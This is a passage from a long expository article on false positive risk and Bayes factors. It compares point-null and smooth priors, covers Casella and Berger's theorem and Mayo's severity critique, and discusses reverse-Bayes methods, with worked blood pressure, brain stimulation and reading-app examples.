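The first three do agree fairly well, but not because the choice of alternative is unimportant. Two of them pick the alternative that suits the data best. The other fixes it in advance, at 2.83 standard errors from zero, but a p-value between 0.05 and 0.001 corresponds to an observed effect between about 2.0 and 3.6 standard errors. The alternative is therefore never more than about 0.8 standard errors from the result. In large samples, being 0.84 standard errors away costs only 30 per cent of the largest possible likelihood. A power of about 80 per cent puts the alternative close to the best-fitting one over just the range of p-values that researchers most often argue about. (The 6.1 per cent for p = 0.01 is slightly below the floor of 6.8 because Colquhoun uses the t distribution for small samples, and the floor assumes normal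 curves.)

The wide bell curves give different results. With r = 31.6, the Bayes factor is roughly 13 to 17 times smaller than Colquhoun's at each of these p-values. A simple alternative can differ just as much if it is far from the data, as when a power of 99.9 per cent gave an FPR of 97 per cent.

The comparison supports the narrower claim that, with even prior odds, p = 0.05 leaves an FPR of at least 13 per cent if the alternative specifies the direction of the effect and at least 23 per cent if it does not. These minimums come from the methods most favourable to a discovery. Less favourable alternatives raise the FPR, so no choice of alternative can reduce it to 5 per cent.

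The floor is less useful for smaller p-values. Berger and Sellke point out that although a high floor is a reason not to reject the null, a low one does not justify rejecting it, because the actual risk may be much higher. At p = 0.001, the floor for single-peaked alternatives is 1.8 per cent, but a researcher whose alternative is the widest bell curve in the table should put the risk at 12 per cent. Sellke and colleagues concede that their calibration is biased against the null for the same reason, and prefer a full analysis whenever the researcher can specify an alternative.

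To justify rejecting the null, one needs a ceiling on the FPR. Berger and Sellke thought that setting one would always require a subjective opinion about effect sizes. Bickel (2021) proposes checking the model instead. If a p-value as small as the one observed was very improbable under the prior, the result casts doubt on the prior, and the researcher should revise it. Requiring the prior to pass this check limits how probable the null can be after the result. Suppose the null starts at 0.5, and the researcher discards any prior under which p ≤ 0.05 had less than a 10 per cent chance. By Bayes' theorem, the null's probability given a significant result is then at most 0.5 × 0.05/0.10, or 25 per cent. This ceiling applies to the p-less-than risk, so the risk for a result of exactly 0.05 can be higher.

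### Does the best-fitting alternative deserve 87 per cent?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to the probability that this calculation gives the alternative. If the null has a probability of 12.8 per cent, the best-fitting alternative has the remaining 87.2 per cent. In the blood pressure trial, that alternative is that the drug lowers pressure by exactly 3.92 mmHg, which a significance tester would consider a poor inference.

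Mayo judges a claim by its severity, which is roughly the probability that the test would have given a less impressive result if the claim were false. For the claim that the drug lowers pressure at all, the severity is 97.5 per cent, because a drug with no effect would show a fall smaller than 3.92 mmHg that often. For the claim that it lowers pressure by more than 2 mmHg, the severity is 83 per cent. For a fall of more than 3.92 mmHg it is only 50 per cent, because a drug with a true effect of 3.92 mmHg would show a smaller fall half the time. In *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?* (2018), Mayo uses the last kind of claim as a standard example of a very poorly warranted one. By this standard, the critics of p-values are the ones who exaggerate the evidence, because they give a probability of 87 per cent to an effect size that is only a 50 per cent lower confidence bound.

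However, the 50 per cent applies to all falls larger than 3.92 mmHg, while the 87 per cent applies to a fall of exactly 3.92 mmHg when zero is the only other possibility. Berger and Sellke use that exact value to find a lower bound on the support for the null against any alternative, not to conclude that the drug lowers pressure by 3.92 mmHg. They say that choosing it almost certainly biases the evidence strongly against the null.

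Mayo's objection is stronger against someone who treats the observed effect as the actual alternative, as Colquhoun did with the brain stimulation study. The FPR of 18 per cent is then an estimate rather than a minimum, and it assigns a probability of 82 per cent to an effect size that nobody had proposed before seeing the data. Mayo (2025) recommends adding a severity assessment to Bayes factor tests in general, which would at least show readers which effect sizes the data have ruled out.

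Critics of p-values often say that they are making the strongest possible case for the alternative. Mayo objects, in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2021), that if they were, they would not keep a lump of prior probability on zero. The objection is fair for the 12.8 per cent, because that calculation uses the effect size that best fits the data but leaves the null's prior probability at 0.5. It does not apply to the Bayes factor of 6.8, which is the same whatever the null's prior probability. In their reply to commentators, Berger and Sellke wondered whether they would have met less resistance if they had made the Bayes factor their central measure and left prior beliefs out of it.

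## What happens if no probability is placed on an effect of exactly zero?

All of these lower bounds come from giving the exact null a nonzero probability. Without it, the p-value and the Bayesian probability can be equal.

Suppose that, before the blood pressure trial, every possible effect was equally probable, whether a fall or a rise. Multiplying this flat prior by the likelihood does not change the likelihood's shape. After the trial, the true effect therefore follows a bell curve centred on the observed fall of 3.92 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, the standard error. Zero lies 1.96 standard deviations from the centre, so

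probability that the drug does nothing or raises pressure = Φ(−3.92/2) = Φ(−1.96) = 0.025

The one-sided p-value is also 0.025. It is the area above 3.92 under a bell curve centred on zero, while the posterior probability is the area below zero under the same curve shifted to centre on 3.92. The curve is symmetric, so the two areas are equal.

A smooth prior places no probability on an effect of exactly zero, so the 0.025 is only the risk of getting the direction wrong. The same bell curve gives a 7 per cent probability that the drug either raises pressure or lowers it by less than 1 mmHg.

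Statisticians read tail areas this way before Fisher. As Senn recounts in *The pathetic P-value*, Student's 1908 paper compared two sleeping drugs in the same patients and found a probability of 0.9985 that one was better, or odds of 666 to 1. Fisher kept the tail area but dropped this interpretation because it relied on a doubtful assumption about the prior. Senn therefore rejects the claim that Fisher gave scientists an easier route to significance than the Bayesian one they already had. On his account, those who say p-values exaggerate the evidence are disagreeing with other Bayesians about the prior.

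### The same bell curve with and without a lump

Nobody thinks that a drug is as likely to change blood pressure by 1,000 mmHg as by 1 mmHg, so a bell curve centred on zero is a more believable smooth prior. If its standard deviation is r standard errors, then

probability of zero effect or the opposite direction = Φ(−zr/√(1 + r²))

The table compares this with the FPR when the null has a prior probability of 0.5 and the same bell curve describes only the alternative. Each row is for a trial with 50 patients per group and p = 0.05.

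| Standard deviation of effects | r | Smooth prior: probability that the drug does nothing or raises pressure | Lump prior: probability that the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg | 1 | 8.3% | 35% |
| 6 mmHg | 3 | 3.1% | 36% |
| 20 mmHg | 10 | 2.6% | 60% |
| 63 mmHg | 31.6 | 2.5% | 82% |

As a smooth prior widens, the probability that the true effect has the opposite sign to the estimate falls to the one-sided p-value and then barely changes. A researcher who asks only about the effect's direction can therefore safely use a vague prior for its size.

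### Casella and Berger's theorem

In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987), Casella and Berger proved that the agreement does not depend on the bell shape. (This is Roger Berger; Sellke's co-author is James Berger.) Their null is that the effect is zero or negative, and the observed effect is positive. They consider every smooth prior that is symmetric about zero and never rises with distance from zero. The lowest posterior probability that any of these priors can give the null equals the one-sided p-value.

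Any such prior is, as before, a stack of flat slabs centred on zero, and its posterior probability is an average over the slabs, so the proof needs to check only single slabs. For a slab running from −k to +k standard errors,

probability of the null = (area under the likelihood from −k to 0) / (area under the likelihood from −k to k)

Widening the slab slightly adds a thin strip at each end. When k is close to zero, the two strips fit the data about equally well, and the probability of the null is one half. As k grows, the negative strip contributes a shrinking share of the added likelihood. That share is always below the current probability of the null, so each widening lowers the probability. It is therefore lowest when the slab is infinitely wide, which is the flat prior and gives the p-value. In the blood pressure trial, a slab from −2 to +2 mmHg gives 14 per cent, one from −4 to +4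 gives 4.8 per cent, and one from −10 to +10 gives 2.5 per cent.

The proof assumes that errors are symmetric and that a larger observed effect always favours larger true effects over smaller ones. Normal errors meet both conditions. For some other distributions, the lowest probability is below the p-value.

Casella and Berger concluded that p-values need not overstate the evidence against a null hypothesis. James Dickey, commenting on the paper, drew nearly the opposite lesson. The p-value is the lowest probability that any prior in the class gives the null, and only the infinitely wide prior reaches it, so every realistic prior in the class leaves the null more probable than p.

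How much more probable depends on the width of the prior. Another commentator, Carl Morris, showed this with three imaginary opinion polls for a candidate called Allen. In each poll, the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that Allen is not ahead is about 0.021. Past elections were close, so Morris gave Allen's true support a bell curve centred on 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In their reply, Berger and Sellke applied the same figures to a trial comparing two new treatments, with an even chance that the treatments do not differ at all.

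| Sample size | Observed share | Probability that Allen is behind (smooth prior) | Probability of no difference between treatments (lump prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 20% | 44% |
| 200 | 57.5% | 4.7% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 52.3% | 2.4% | 39% |

With 20 voters, the p-value is badly misleading even about whether Allen is ahead. Morris's prior allows little except a slight lead or a slight deficit, and support of 75 per cent would be surprising in either case, only a little less so if Allen were ahead. The p-value becomes a good guide only when the sample is large enough to detect the sort of lead Allen might have. Casella and Berger accepted the example and replied that the p-value and the posterior probability ought to disagree when prior information is this precise. In the treatment trial, however, no sample size makes the two measures agree. With 2,000 observations, the power to detect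 a typical effect is over 99 per cent, but the probability of no difference is still about 18 times the p-value.

### Why the lump makes such a difference

In *Double Jeopardy*, Senn explains the gap by pairing each possible effect under the alternative with an equally probable one under the null. Under a flat smooth prior, the partner of a fall in blood pressure is a rise of the same size. If the trial found a fall, the fall in each pair fits the data better than the rise. Under a lump prior, which provides what Senn calls "an inexhaustible supply" of zeros, the partner is always zero.

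The table shows how many times more probable the observed fall of 3.92 mmHg is under each true fall than under its partner.

| True fall | Compared with a rise of the same size | Compared with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg | 50 | 4.3 |
| 4 mmHg | 2,500 | 6.8 |
| 8 mmHg | 6.5 million | 0.85 |
| 12 mmHg | 16 billion | 0.002 |

A true fall of 12 mmHg fits the data badly, but a rise of 12 mmHg fits far worse, so under the smooth prior this pair still counts in the drug's favour. Under the lump prior, the fall is compared with zero, and the data favour zero by about 500 to 1. A wide alternative contains many such falls, and each adds to the support for the null.

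The false positive risk has little to do with whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. If the null is exactly zero and the alternative allows only decreases, a one-sided p of 0.05 still leaves a false positive risk of at least 21 per cent. Changing the null from "exactly zero" to "zero or worse" hardly affects the p-value, because the p-value for "zero or worse" is also calculated at zero. Senn notes that one can regard this as a strength or a weakness.

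### Why Jeffreys put probability on zero

Senn traces the lump to a problem that the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad raised in 1918. A bag holds n counters, and before anyone draws from it, every possible number of white ones is equally probable. Someone draws m counters and all of them are white. Then

probability that the next counter is white = (m + 1)/(m + 2)

probability that every counter in the bag is white = (m + 1)/(n + 1)

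After 1,000 counters drawn from a bag of a million have all been white, the next one has a 99.9 per cent probability of being white, but the general law that all the counters are white has a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Jeffreys thought this absurd because it doesn't match how anyone forms beliefs. A person who had seen one in a thousand of the feathered animals in England, all of them with beaks, would have to give a probability of about 1/1,000 to the law that all feathered animals have beaks.

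To fix this, Jeffreys gave the law half of the prior probability and spread the other half over the alternatives. The probability of drawing 1,000 white counters is 1 under the law and 1/1,001 under the spread-out alternatives. After such a draw, the odds in favour of the law are therefore about 1,000 to 1, so observation can now confirm it.

A smooth prior gives a probability of zero to the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero. Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it, so no amount of data can raise this one above zero. For a scientist testing whether a physical theory holds exactly, this is a good reason to put a lump of prior probability on the point null. The reason is weaker in a drug trial, where nobody needs to establish that the effect is exactly zero. With a smooth prior, a large enough trial can still make it almost certain that a drug changes blood pressure by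 less than half a mmHg.

### Is any effect exactly zero?

Colquhoun had suggested that giving both groups the same pill is an easy way to make the null exactly true. In 2019 Arandjelović objected, in *A More Principled Use of the p-Value*, that no two pills are exactly identical. Colquhoun considered this pedantic, and added that using the likelihood ratio does not commit anyone to an effect of exactly zero, because a low ratio means only that the evidence for a real effect is weak.

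Berger and Delampady (1987), who defend point nulls, concede in *Testing Precise Hypotheses* that an effect is rarely, and perhaps never, exactly zero. Even if talking to plants does nothing for their growth, small biases in the experiment would probably produce some difference. Vitamin C surely has some effect on the common cold, however minuscule. Like Berger and Sellke, they treat the point null as an approximation to a narrow band around zero, so the useful question is whether testing the band gives about the same result as testing the point.

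A point null is a good approximation to a band around zero if the band is narrow compared with the standard error. For z = 1.96, Berger and Delampady find that replacing the band with a point changes the p-value by no more than 10 per cent if the band extends up to 0.22 standard errors on each side of zero. The Bayes factor is less sensitive, so the band can extend to about 0.47 standard errors on each side for the same 10 per cent limit, provided that the alternative puts little probability inside the band. In the blood pressure trial, those distances are 0.44 and 0.94 mmHg.

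The floor of 22.7 per cent for symmetric alternatives holds for a band of up to 1.92 mmHg either side of zero, but the p-value for a band that wide is 0.16 rather than 0.05, because a drug at the edge of the band would show a change of at least 3.92 mmHg in 16 per cent of trials. That p-value is not far below the floor, so Berger and Sellke's theorem supports the claim that p-values greatly overstate the evidence only when the band is well within one standard error of zero.

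The next table shows the gap closing. Half of the prior probability is spread evenly over the band, and the other half follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, restricted to values outside the band. In each row, the observed fall gives p = 0.05 for a test of the whole band.

| Effects counted as negligible | Fall that gives p = 0.05 | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 3.92 mmHg | 36% |
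| Up to 0.5 mmHg either way | 4.04 mmHg | 33% |
| Up to 2 mmHg either way | 5.29 mmHg | 18% |
| Up to 4 mmHg either way | 7.29 mmHg | 10% |

Berger and Delampady plot the same transition for their lower bound, which falls from 29 per cent for a point null towards 5 per cent for a very wide band. When the band is wide, a result near one edge is so far from the other edge that the test is effectively one-sided, and Casella and Berger's result applies.

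So pointing out that no effect is exactly zero is not enough to defend the p-value. With 50 patients per group, defining "no effect" as less than 0.5 mmHg rather than exactly zero makes hardly any difference. With 5,000 per group, the standard error is 0.2 mmHg, so the same range extends 2.5 standard errors either side of zero. A fall of 0.39 mmHg would then give p = 0.05 against exactly zero, even though it lies inside the range defined as negligible.

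### Is it fair to give the null a probability of 0.5?

Casella and Berger doubt that any prior that puts a lump of probability on exactly zero can be impartial. Suppose the null is that a drug does nothing or does harm, and its prior probability is one half. That half could be spread over harmful effects of many sizes. But if the trial found a benefit, zero fits the result better than any harmful effect does, so putting the whole half on zero makes the null's posterior probability as high as possible.

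This is correct as mathematics, but whether it amounts to bias depends on what people believe about the drug. Berger and Sellke replied that most people are quite ready to believe that vitamin C does no harm to someone with a cold, and also give substantial weight to its having little or no effect. A prior that spread their doubts evenly over every degree of harm would misrepresent them. The statistician Stephen Vardeman disagreed, arguing that no scientist asked to sketch their beliefs about the speed of light would draw a curve with a spike at the current best value. Both examples are convincing, but they concern different kinds of quantity, because we have a reason to think a remedy's effect might be close to zero and no comparable reason to think the speed of light matches today's best estimate exactly.

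The size of the lump is a separate complaint. In a passage that Colquhoun quotes, Casella and Berger say they would be surprised if most researchers gave the null "even a 10% prior probability", since researchers do not run experiments that they expect to fail half the time. With a prior probability of 0.1 for the null, Colquhoun's likelihood ratio of 2.76 gives

FPR = 1 / (1 + 2.76 × 9) = 0.039

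which is slightly less than the p-value of 0.05.

Berger and Sellke ask who would be convinced by a researcher who gave the null a probability of 0.1 before the experiment and 0.05 after it, then announced that it should be rejected. Most of the researcher's confidence was there before the experiment, which only halved the probability of the null. Colquhoun similarly doubts that a journal would accept a discovery that depended on the author being almost 90 per cent sure of it in advance. Colquhoun also thinks Casella and Berger have too much faith in researchers' guesses, because most bright ideas turn out to be wrong.

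Casella and Berger may well be right about what researchers believe. But researchers report tests mainly for readers who do not share their confidence, and that confidence is a poor starting point for those readers.

Evidence on how often the null is true would help, but it is hard to get. Error Statistics' *D Lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors* (2022) answers a claim that the null must be false in most clinical trials. Lakens points out that only 49.8 per cent of 11,852 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials, found a significant effect. This does not show that the other half of the treatments were useless, since a meta-analysis can miss a small effect. If true nulls give significant results 5 per cent of the time and every real effect is detected, 47 per cent of the effects were real. Lower power would imply a higher figure,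 and an average power of about 55 per cent would make it 90 per cent, as Casella and Berger would expect. The Cochrane results are therefore compatible with either side's prior. They also cover only treatments that had already been tested in several trials, and untested ideas probably work less often.

### Does a 5 per cent standard count simplicity twice?

In his "double jeopardy" argument, Senn provisionally accepts the lump of probability on zero, but objects to also requiring the null's probability to fall below 0.05 before rejecting it, because this would count the null's simplicity twice. Scientists hesitate to add a new effect to their theories because a theory without it is simpler. With a smooth prior, they express this caution by demanding a small tail area, such as 0.05. Jeffreys expressed it through the prior, by giving half of the probability to a single value, and held that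 the only ground for keeping a simple law is the belief that it is quite likely to be true. Senn argues that once the data have revised that belief, a researcher should prefer the more probable hypothesis. He compares keeping the 0.05 requirement to a doctor who switches from dosing children by age to dosing them by weight but uses the same number of kilograms as years.

The p-value required depends heavily on the choice of standard. With a lump of 0.5 at zero and a bell curve of 6 mmHg (r = 3), the null becomes less probable than the alternative at z = 1.60, or p = 0.11. By this standard, the usual threshold of 0.05 is too strict. Reducing the null's probability to 0.05 requires z = 3.02, or p = 0.0026.

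Senn finds support in the Akaike information criterion, a widely used rule for choosing between simpler and more complex models. When the complex model has one extra parameter, the rule favours it if z is above about 1.41, equivalent to a significance threshold of 16 per cent. Senn suggests that this should baffle anyone who believes significance tests make it too easy to accept new effects. A rival rule, the Bayesian information criterion, becomes stricter as the sample grows.

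Colquhoun replied in the comments below Senn's article that the 5 per cent was only an example, and that readers could choose any standard they liked. Colquhoun's main answer was that an experimenter wants to rule out the possibility that the drug and the placebo are the same, and a smooth prior can't help with that because it gives that possibility zero probability from the start. In 2019 Colquhoun added that without hard evidence for the prior, choosing one that makes the FPR equal the p-value is a "parlour trick", since the two measure different things. But Colquhoun conceded that a lump of probability at zero gives a higher FPR than many other priors, and called it a sceptical prior suited to a drug regulator.

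Senn's argument is a good reason not to treat 5 per cent as the natural standard for an FPR, but it does not change the FPR itself. In the example with r = 3, a researcher who follows Senn's advice and accepts the alternative at p = 0.05 will still be wrong in 36 per cent of such cases if the prior is right. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake does. A regulator may insist on an FPR of 5 per cent because licensing a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without any benefit. This reason is unrelated to simplicity, so it does not count simplicity twice. Vardeman went further and proposed representing scientists' reluctance to change a theory with losses instead of a lump of prior probability.

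### Which studies suit each prior?

Scientific papers rarely make clear which hypothesis their authors had in mind. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV* maintains that virtually everyone who uses p-values is testing a point null, usually with a two-sided test. Colquhoun makes a similar claim, and Senn replies that working scientists mostly do not know which hypothesis they are testing. Senn cites a study of lizards that devotes 17 lines to its statistical methods but never states a hypothesis. Casella and Berger, quoted in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance*, thought that statisticians should teach researchers to formulate their hypotheses properly instead of analysing "misspecified problems".

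A lump of probability at zero is the better description when there is a specific reason why the effect might be absent or negligible. The clearest case is homeopathic pills that are chemically identical to the placebo. In early screening of new compounds, many will do nothing of interest, and in a search of the genome, most variants have no detectable connection with the disease. Experiments on extrasensory perception and tests of exact physical theories are other examples. In all these cases, a reader of a positive result first wants to know whether there is any effect.

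A smooth prior is better when an effect of some size is almost certain and the choice depends on its direction. A hospital choosing between two established blood pressure drugs has no reason to expect them to be equally good to within a fraction of a mmHg, and if they were, choosing the worse one would do no harm. Senn argues that the priority in drug development is to avoid deciding that a new treatment is better than the standard one when it is worse. The probability of a wrong sign measures this risk directly. Elections are similar, since an exact tie among millions of voters is too improbable to justify a lump of probability at zero.

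Many placebo-controlled trials fall between these cases. A new drug from a well-understood class very probably does something, but the effect might be too small to matter, and harm is less likely than benefit. A smaller lump of probability at exactly zero, or a smooth curve with much of its probability close to zero, would describe this better than either standard prior. Berger and Delampady warn that choosing between a one-sided null and a point null needs care, because the choice changes the p-value by a factor of only two but typically changes the Bayes factor by ten or more.

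## How should a researcher choose the alternative and report the result?

A 2014 paper in *Science* tested whether magnetic stimulation of the brain improves memory. Volunteers saw faces and tried to recall the word paired with each. Their scores rose by 1.88 words more after real stimulation than after sham stimulation, from a baseline of about ten words. The standard error was 0.85 words, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.055 to 3.7 words, and p was 0.043. The paper concluded that stimulation "improved associative memory performance".

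As noted earlier, Colquhoun puts the FPR for this result at 23 per cent if the experiment had adequate power and 18 per cent if the alternative is the observed effect. Colquhoun admits that adequate power may be optimistic with a sample size of eight. (The original test had 15 degrees of freedom, which suggests 16 people who each had both treatments. Colquhoun's calculation has two groups of eight, but the observed effect is 2.21 standard errors from zero either way, so the FPR hardly changes.)

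The table lists these two figures alongside those for the other priors. From the third row down, the figures use the normal approximation, in which p = 0.043 corresponds to z = 2.02.

| Prior | What it assumes about stimulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One effect size, power 0.78 | If it works, it changes the score by about 2.4 words | FPR 23% |
| Observed effect, t distribution | If it works, it changes the score by exactly 1.88 words | FPR 18% |
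| Best symmetric alternative | A gain or a loss of the observed size, equally likely | FPR 21% |
| −e p ln p | No particular size, but real effects make p-values pile up towards zero | FPR 27% |
| Best bell curve | Gains and losses with a standard deviation of 1.5 words | FPR 30% |
| Bell curve ten standard errors wide | Gains and losses with a standard deviation of 8.5 words | FPR 57% |
| Flat smooth prior | Every gain and loss equally probable, with no extra weight on zero | 2% chance of the wrong direction |

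The 18 and 21 per cent figures come from the same alternative, because Colquhoun's factor of 2 allows for a loss as well as a gain. They differ only because the 18 per cent figure uses the t distribution.

Some of these assumptions are much more believable than others. The bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.5 words gives a 12 per cent probability to a loss of more than ten words, which is hardly possible for people who recall only about ten. Nobody could have proposed an effect of exactly 1.88 words before the experiment. A bell curve with a standard deviation of one to three words is more believable, and every curve in that range gives an FPR between 30 and 36 per cent. If the researchers had committed themselves in advance to an improvement, the range would be 18 to 22 per cent. The exact width of the curve therefore matters little here, and the prior probability matters far more.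 Someone who gave this kind of stimulation a one in ten chance of affecting memory should put the FPR at about 80 per cent.

Later work has changed what that prior probability should be. *Episodic memory improvements due to noninvasive stimulation targeting the cortical–hippocampal network*, a replication and extension experiment, lists four other studies that found better recollection after stimulation of the same brain network. Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory*, find a robust improvement when the stimulation targets parieto-occipital parts of the network. Joel Voss worked on both the meta-analysis and the 2014 study, so the evidence is not wholly independent. If the effect is real, the 2014 result was a true positive, but that does not make an FPR of 30 per cent wrong,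 because seven in ten results with that risk should be real.

### Where can an alternative come from?

Many researchers have already chosen an effect size to calculate their sample size. Using it as the alternative has the great advantage that they recorded it before collecting the data. But some researchers plan a study around the effect they expect, and others around the smallest effect they would care about. Only the expected effect is a prediction.

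Patra and Jha (2026) use an imaginary trial to show why this matters in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of reform in statistical practice. A school district gives a reading app to 100 pupils and compares them with 100 others. It decides beforehand that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations (SD) would not justify the cost. The pupils with the app score 0.30 SD higher, so z = 2.12 and p = 0.034. Against an alternative of exactly 0.2 SD in the app's favour, the likelihood ratio is 7.4 and the FPR is 12 per cent.

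A nationwide trial with 10,000 pupils per group then finds a gain of 0.03 SD, which also gives p = 0.034. Against the same alternative, the data now favour the null by more than 10^30 to 1. This is overwhelming evidence that the app does not raise scores by 0.2 SD, so the district can decline to buy it. But it is no evidence that the app does nothing, because the district based the 0.2 SD figure on its budget and nobody had predicted a gain of that size. To test whether the app has any effect, the district needs an alternative that includes the small gains an app might plausibly produce.

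A theory can supply a sharper prediction. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, retell an example that Jack Good published in 1950. Someone who claims extrasensory perception guesses a series of random digits and gets them all right. Chance would produce n correct guesses with probability 1/10^n and a perfect psychic would produce them with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 10^n, which is 1,000 for three guesses and 10^20 for twenty. But a perfect psychic never errs, so one wrong guess would reduce the ratio to zero, even though chance would almost never produce 19 correct guesses out of 20. A precise theory can therefore get strong support from the data when it is right, but a slight mistake in its details can make the data favour the null. Many theories in medicine and psychology predict only a direction, and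 half a bell curve represents those better than a single point does.

The third source is the record of earlier studies. Patra and Jha describe an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials from Cochrane reviews. It estimated that when p was between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 90 per cent of the time, because selecting significant results also selects overestimates. This coverage gives a rough idea of how large true effects are. If true effects followed a single bell curve centred on zero, 90 per cent coverage would imply an r of about 1.3, so a typical true effect would not be much bigger than its standard error. The real distribution is surely less regular, with some treatments that work very well and many that barely work.

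When this curve is used as a smooth prior, a result with p = 0.05 has a 6 per cent probability of having the wrong sign, and the estimated effect shrinks to 63 per cent of the observed one. If the curve is instead used as the alternative next to a lump of 0.5 on zero, the FPR is 33 per cent. The second use is questionable because the Cochrane trials include treatments that do little or nothing. The curve already includes them, so adding a lump at zero counts them twice. A researcher who wants a lump needs the spread of effects among treatments that work, which is harder to estimate because no list of them exists.

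Past trials are also a guide only to similar trials. The Cochrane figures do not obviously apply to a laboratory study of brain stimulation, for example. Patra and Jha call for comparable estimates in education, psychology, economics and ecology, which would give researchers in those fields a defensible default prior. Published effects also tend to be too large, so a prior based on them would be too wide.

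Taking the alternative from the data needs no outside information, but it can underestimate the FPR. In Colquhoun's 2017 simulations of experiments with 16 people per group and p close to 0.05, the likelihood ratio calculated from the observed effect was always close to 3.64, whereas the ratio for the true effect was 2.76. The observed effect therefore gave an FPR of about 22 per cent instead of 27. At p = 0.01 the two ratios were nearly the same. An FPR calculated from the observed effect is acceptable if the researcher reports it as a minimum.

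Choosing the width of a bell curve after seeing the data is more dangerous, especially if the researcher hopes to find support for the null. Patra and Jha give Bayes factors for their two reading trials under three widths. Those Bayes factors correspond to the following FPRs.

| Standard deviation of possible gains and losses | FPR, 100 pupils per group | FPR, 10,000 pupils per group |
|---|---|---|
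| 0.2 SD | 28% | 60% |
| 0.5 SD | 31% | 79% |
| 1 SD | 44% | 88% |

All six figures are for p = 0.034. An author could present the nationwide result as slightly or strongly favourable to the null by picking a row. The best protection is to state the prior and justify its width in a registered plan before collecting data.

### Working backwards to the prior probability

When people cannot agree on a prior, they can choose a conclusion and ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to reach it. Good proposed this in 1950, and Matthews, Held and Colquhoun have since developed it under the name reverse-Bayes. Rearranging the formula for the FPR gives

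prior probability of a real effect = (1 − FPR) / (1 − FPR + BF × FPR)

For p = 0.05 in Colquhoun's standard example, the Bayes factor is 2.76. To get an FPR of 5 per cent, the researcher needs the prior probability of a real effect to be 0.95/(0.95 + 2.76 × 0.05) = 0.87. The required prior is 0.55 for p = 0.01 and 0.16 for p = 0.001. In the brain stimulation study, it is 0.85 if the alternative assumes adequate power and 0.81 if the alternative is the observed effect.

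Readers can then judge for themselves whether that much prior confidence is reasonable. The author reports this prior without adopting it, and a value of 0.87 usually counts against the claim. Some statisticians regard the method as cheating because it picks a prior to produce a desired answer, which would be a fair objection if the author adopted the prior.

With this method, the researcher doesn't have to choose a prior probability, but the Bayes factor in the formula still depends on the alternative. For p = 0.05, the required prior probability is 0.85 with the best symmetric alternative, 0.90 with the best bell curve and 0.97 with a bell curve ten standard errors wide. All three are high, so a result near 0.05 clearly calls for caution whichever alternative is used. For p = 0.005, the required probability ranges from 0.43 to 0.79 under the same three alternatives, so whether the result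 is convincing depends on which one the reader accepts.

Matthews has also applied the idea to the width of a prior, without any lump at zero. Suppose a sceptic expects effects to follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve is narrow enough, combining it with the data gives a 95 per cent interval that just includes zero. When the confidence interval runs from L to U, the sceptic's own 95 per cent range before the data is then from −S to +S, where

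S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL))

For the brain stimulation study, S is about 7 words. Nearly everyone must have thought beforehand that stimulation was unlikely to change scores by that much from a baseline of ten words. They should therefore still be unsure, by the usual 95 per cent standard, whether it raises or lowers scores.

Held and colleagues apply the formula to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19, where p was 0.0002. A sceptic could dismiss the result only by believing that corticosteroids were unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than about 16 per cent. Doctors can discuss whether that belief is reasonable more easily than they can discuss the probability that the effect is exactly zero.

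In 2017, Colquhoun recommended the reverse-Bayes prior probability as the best single addition to a p-value. By 2019, in the reply to Arandjelović, Colquhoun preferred the FPR at a prior probability of 0.5, written FPR50. Most users find prior probabilities unfamiliar, and calculating the prior that gives an FPR of 5 per cent could make 5 per cent a new threshold. FPR50 is 1/(1 + likelihood ratio), so a reader who distrusts Bayesian methods can treat it as the likelihood ratio on another scale.

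Colquhoun's "minimum" refers only to the prior probability, not to the choice of alternative. An author who reports FPR50 should therefore state the effect size assumed under the alternative. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a value of 18 per cent reflects the study or the choice of alternative.

### Reporting a bound or a whole curve

Daniel Benjamin and James Berger suggested in 2019 that researchers report the largest Bayes factor allowed by the −e p ln p formula next to each p-value. This requires only p, so readers can calculate it for any published paper. In the brain stimulation study, the data favour a real effect by at most 2.7 to 1, which is weak evidence, unless real effects cluster near the observed one, in which case the formula does not apply.

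The bound is much less informative about a result that might be strong. It is 3.2 in both of Patra and Jha's reading trials. With a bell curve of 0.5 SD as the alternative, the Bayes factor is 2.2 in the district trial and 0.27 in the nationwide one. The larger, nationwide trial therefore supports the null, which the bound doesn't show. The bound works as a quick check on claims of discovery, but a researcher with a large sample should do more than calculate it.

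A Bayes factor function avoids choosing one alternative by plotting the Bayes factor against the effect size assumed. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, recommend a prior with two humps, one for a gain and one for a loss, which falls to zero between them. In its simplest version, the height of the prior at an effect of x is proportional to

exp(−m²/x²) / x²

where the humps peak at +m and −m. The researcher calculates the Bayes factor for every m in a range and draws the curve. When m is close to zero, the alternative resembles the null and the Bayes factor is close to 1.

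In Datta and colleagues' example, 100 observations give z = 1. The data favour the null by more than 20 to 1 over any alternative with humps more than 0.32 SD from the null, and by about 150 to 1 when the humps are at 0.50 SD. They favour it by less than 3 to 1 when the humps are within 0.12 SD. Together, these ratios show that the experiment gives strong evidence against medium and large effects but little evidence about small ones. A single Bayes factor would not convey both findings.

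The same calculation for the brain stimulation study, in the normal approximation, gives the following points on the curve.

| Position of the humps | Bayes factor | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 words | 2.0 | 34% |
| 1 word | 1.9 | 34% |
| 2 words | 1.1 | 47% |
| 3 words | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 words | 0.07 | 94% |

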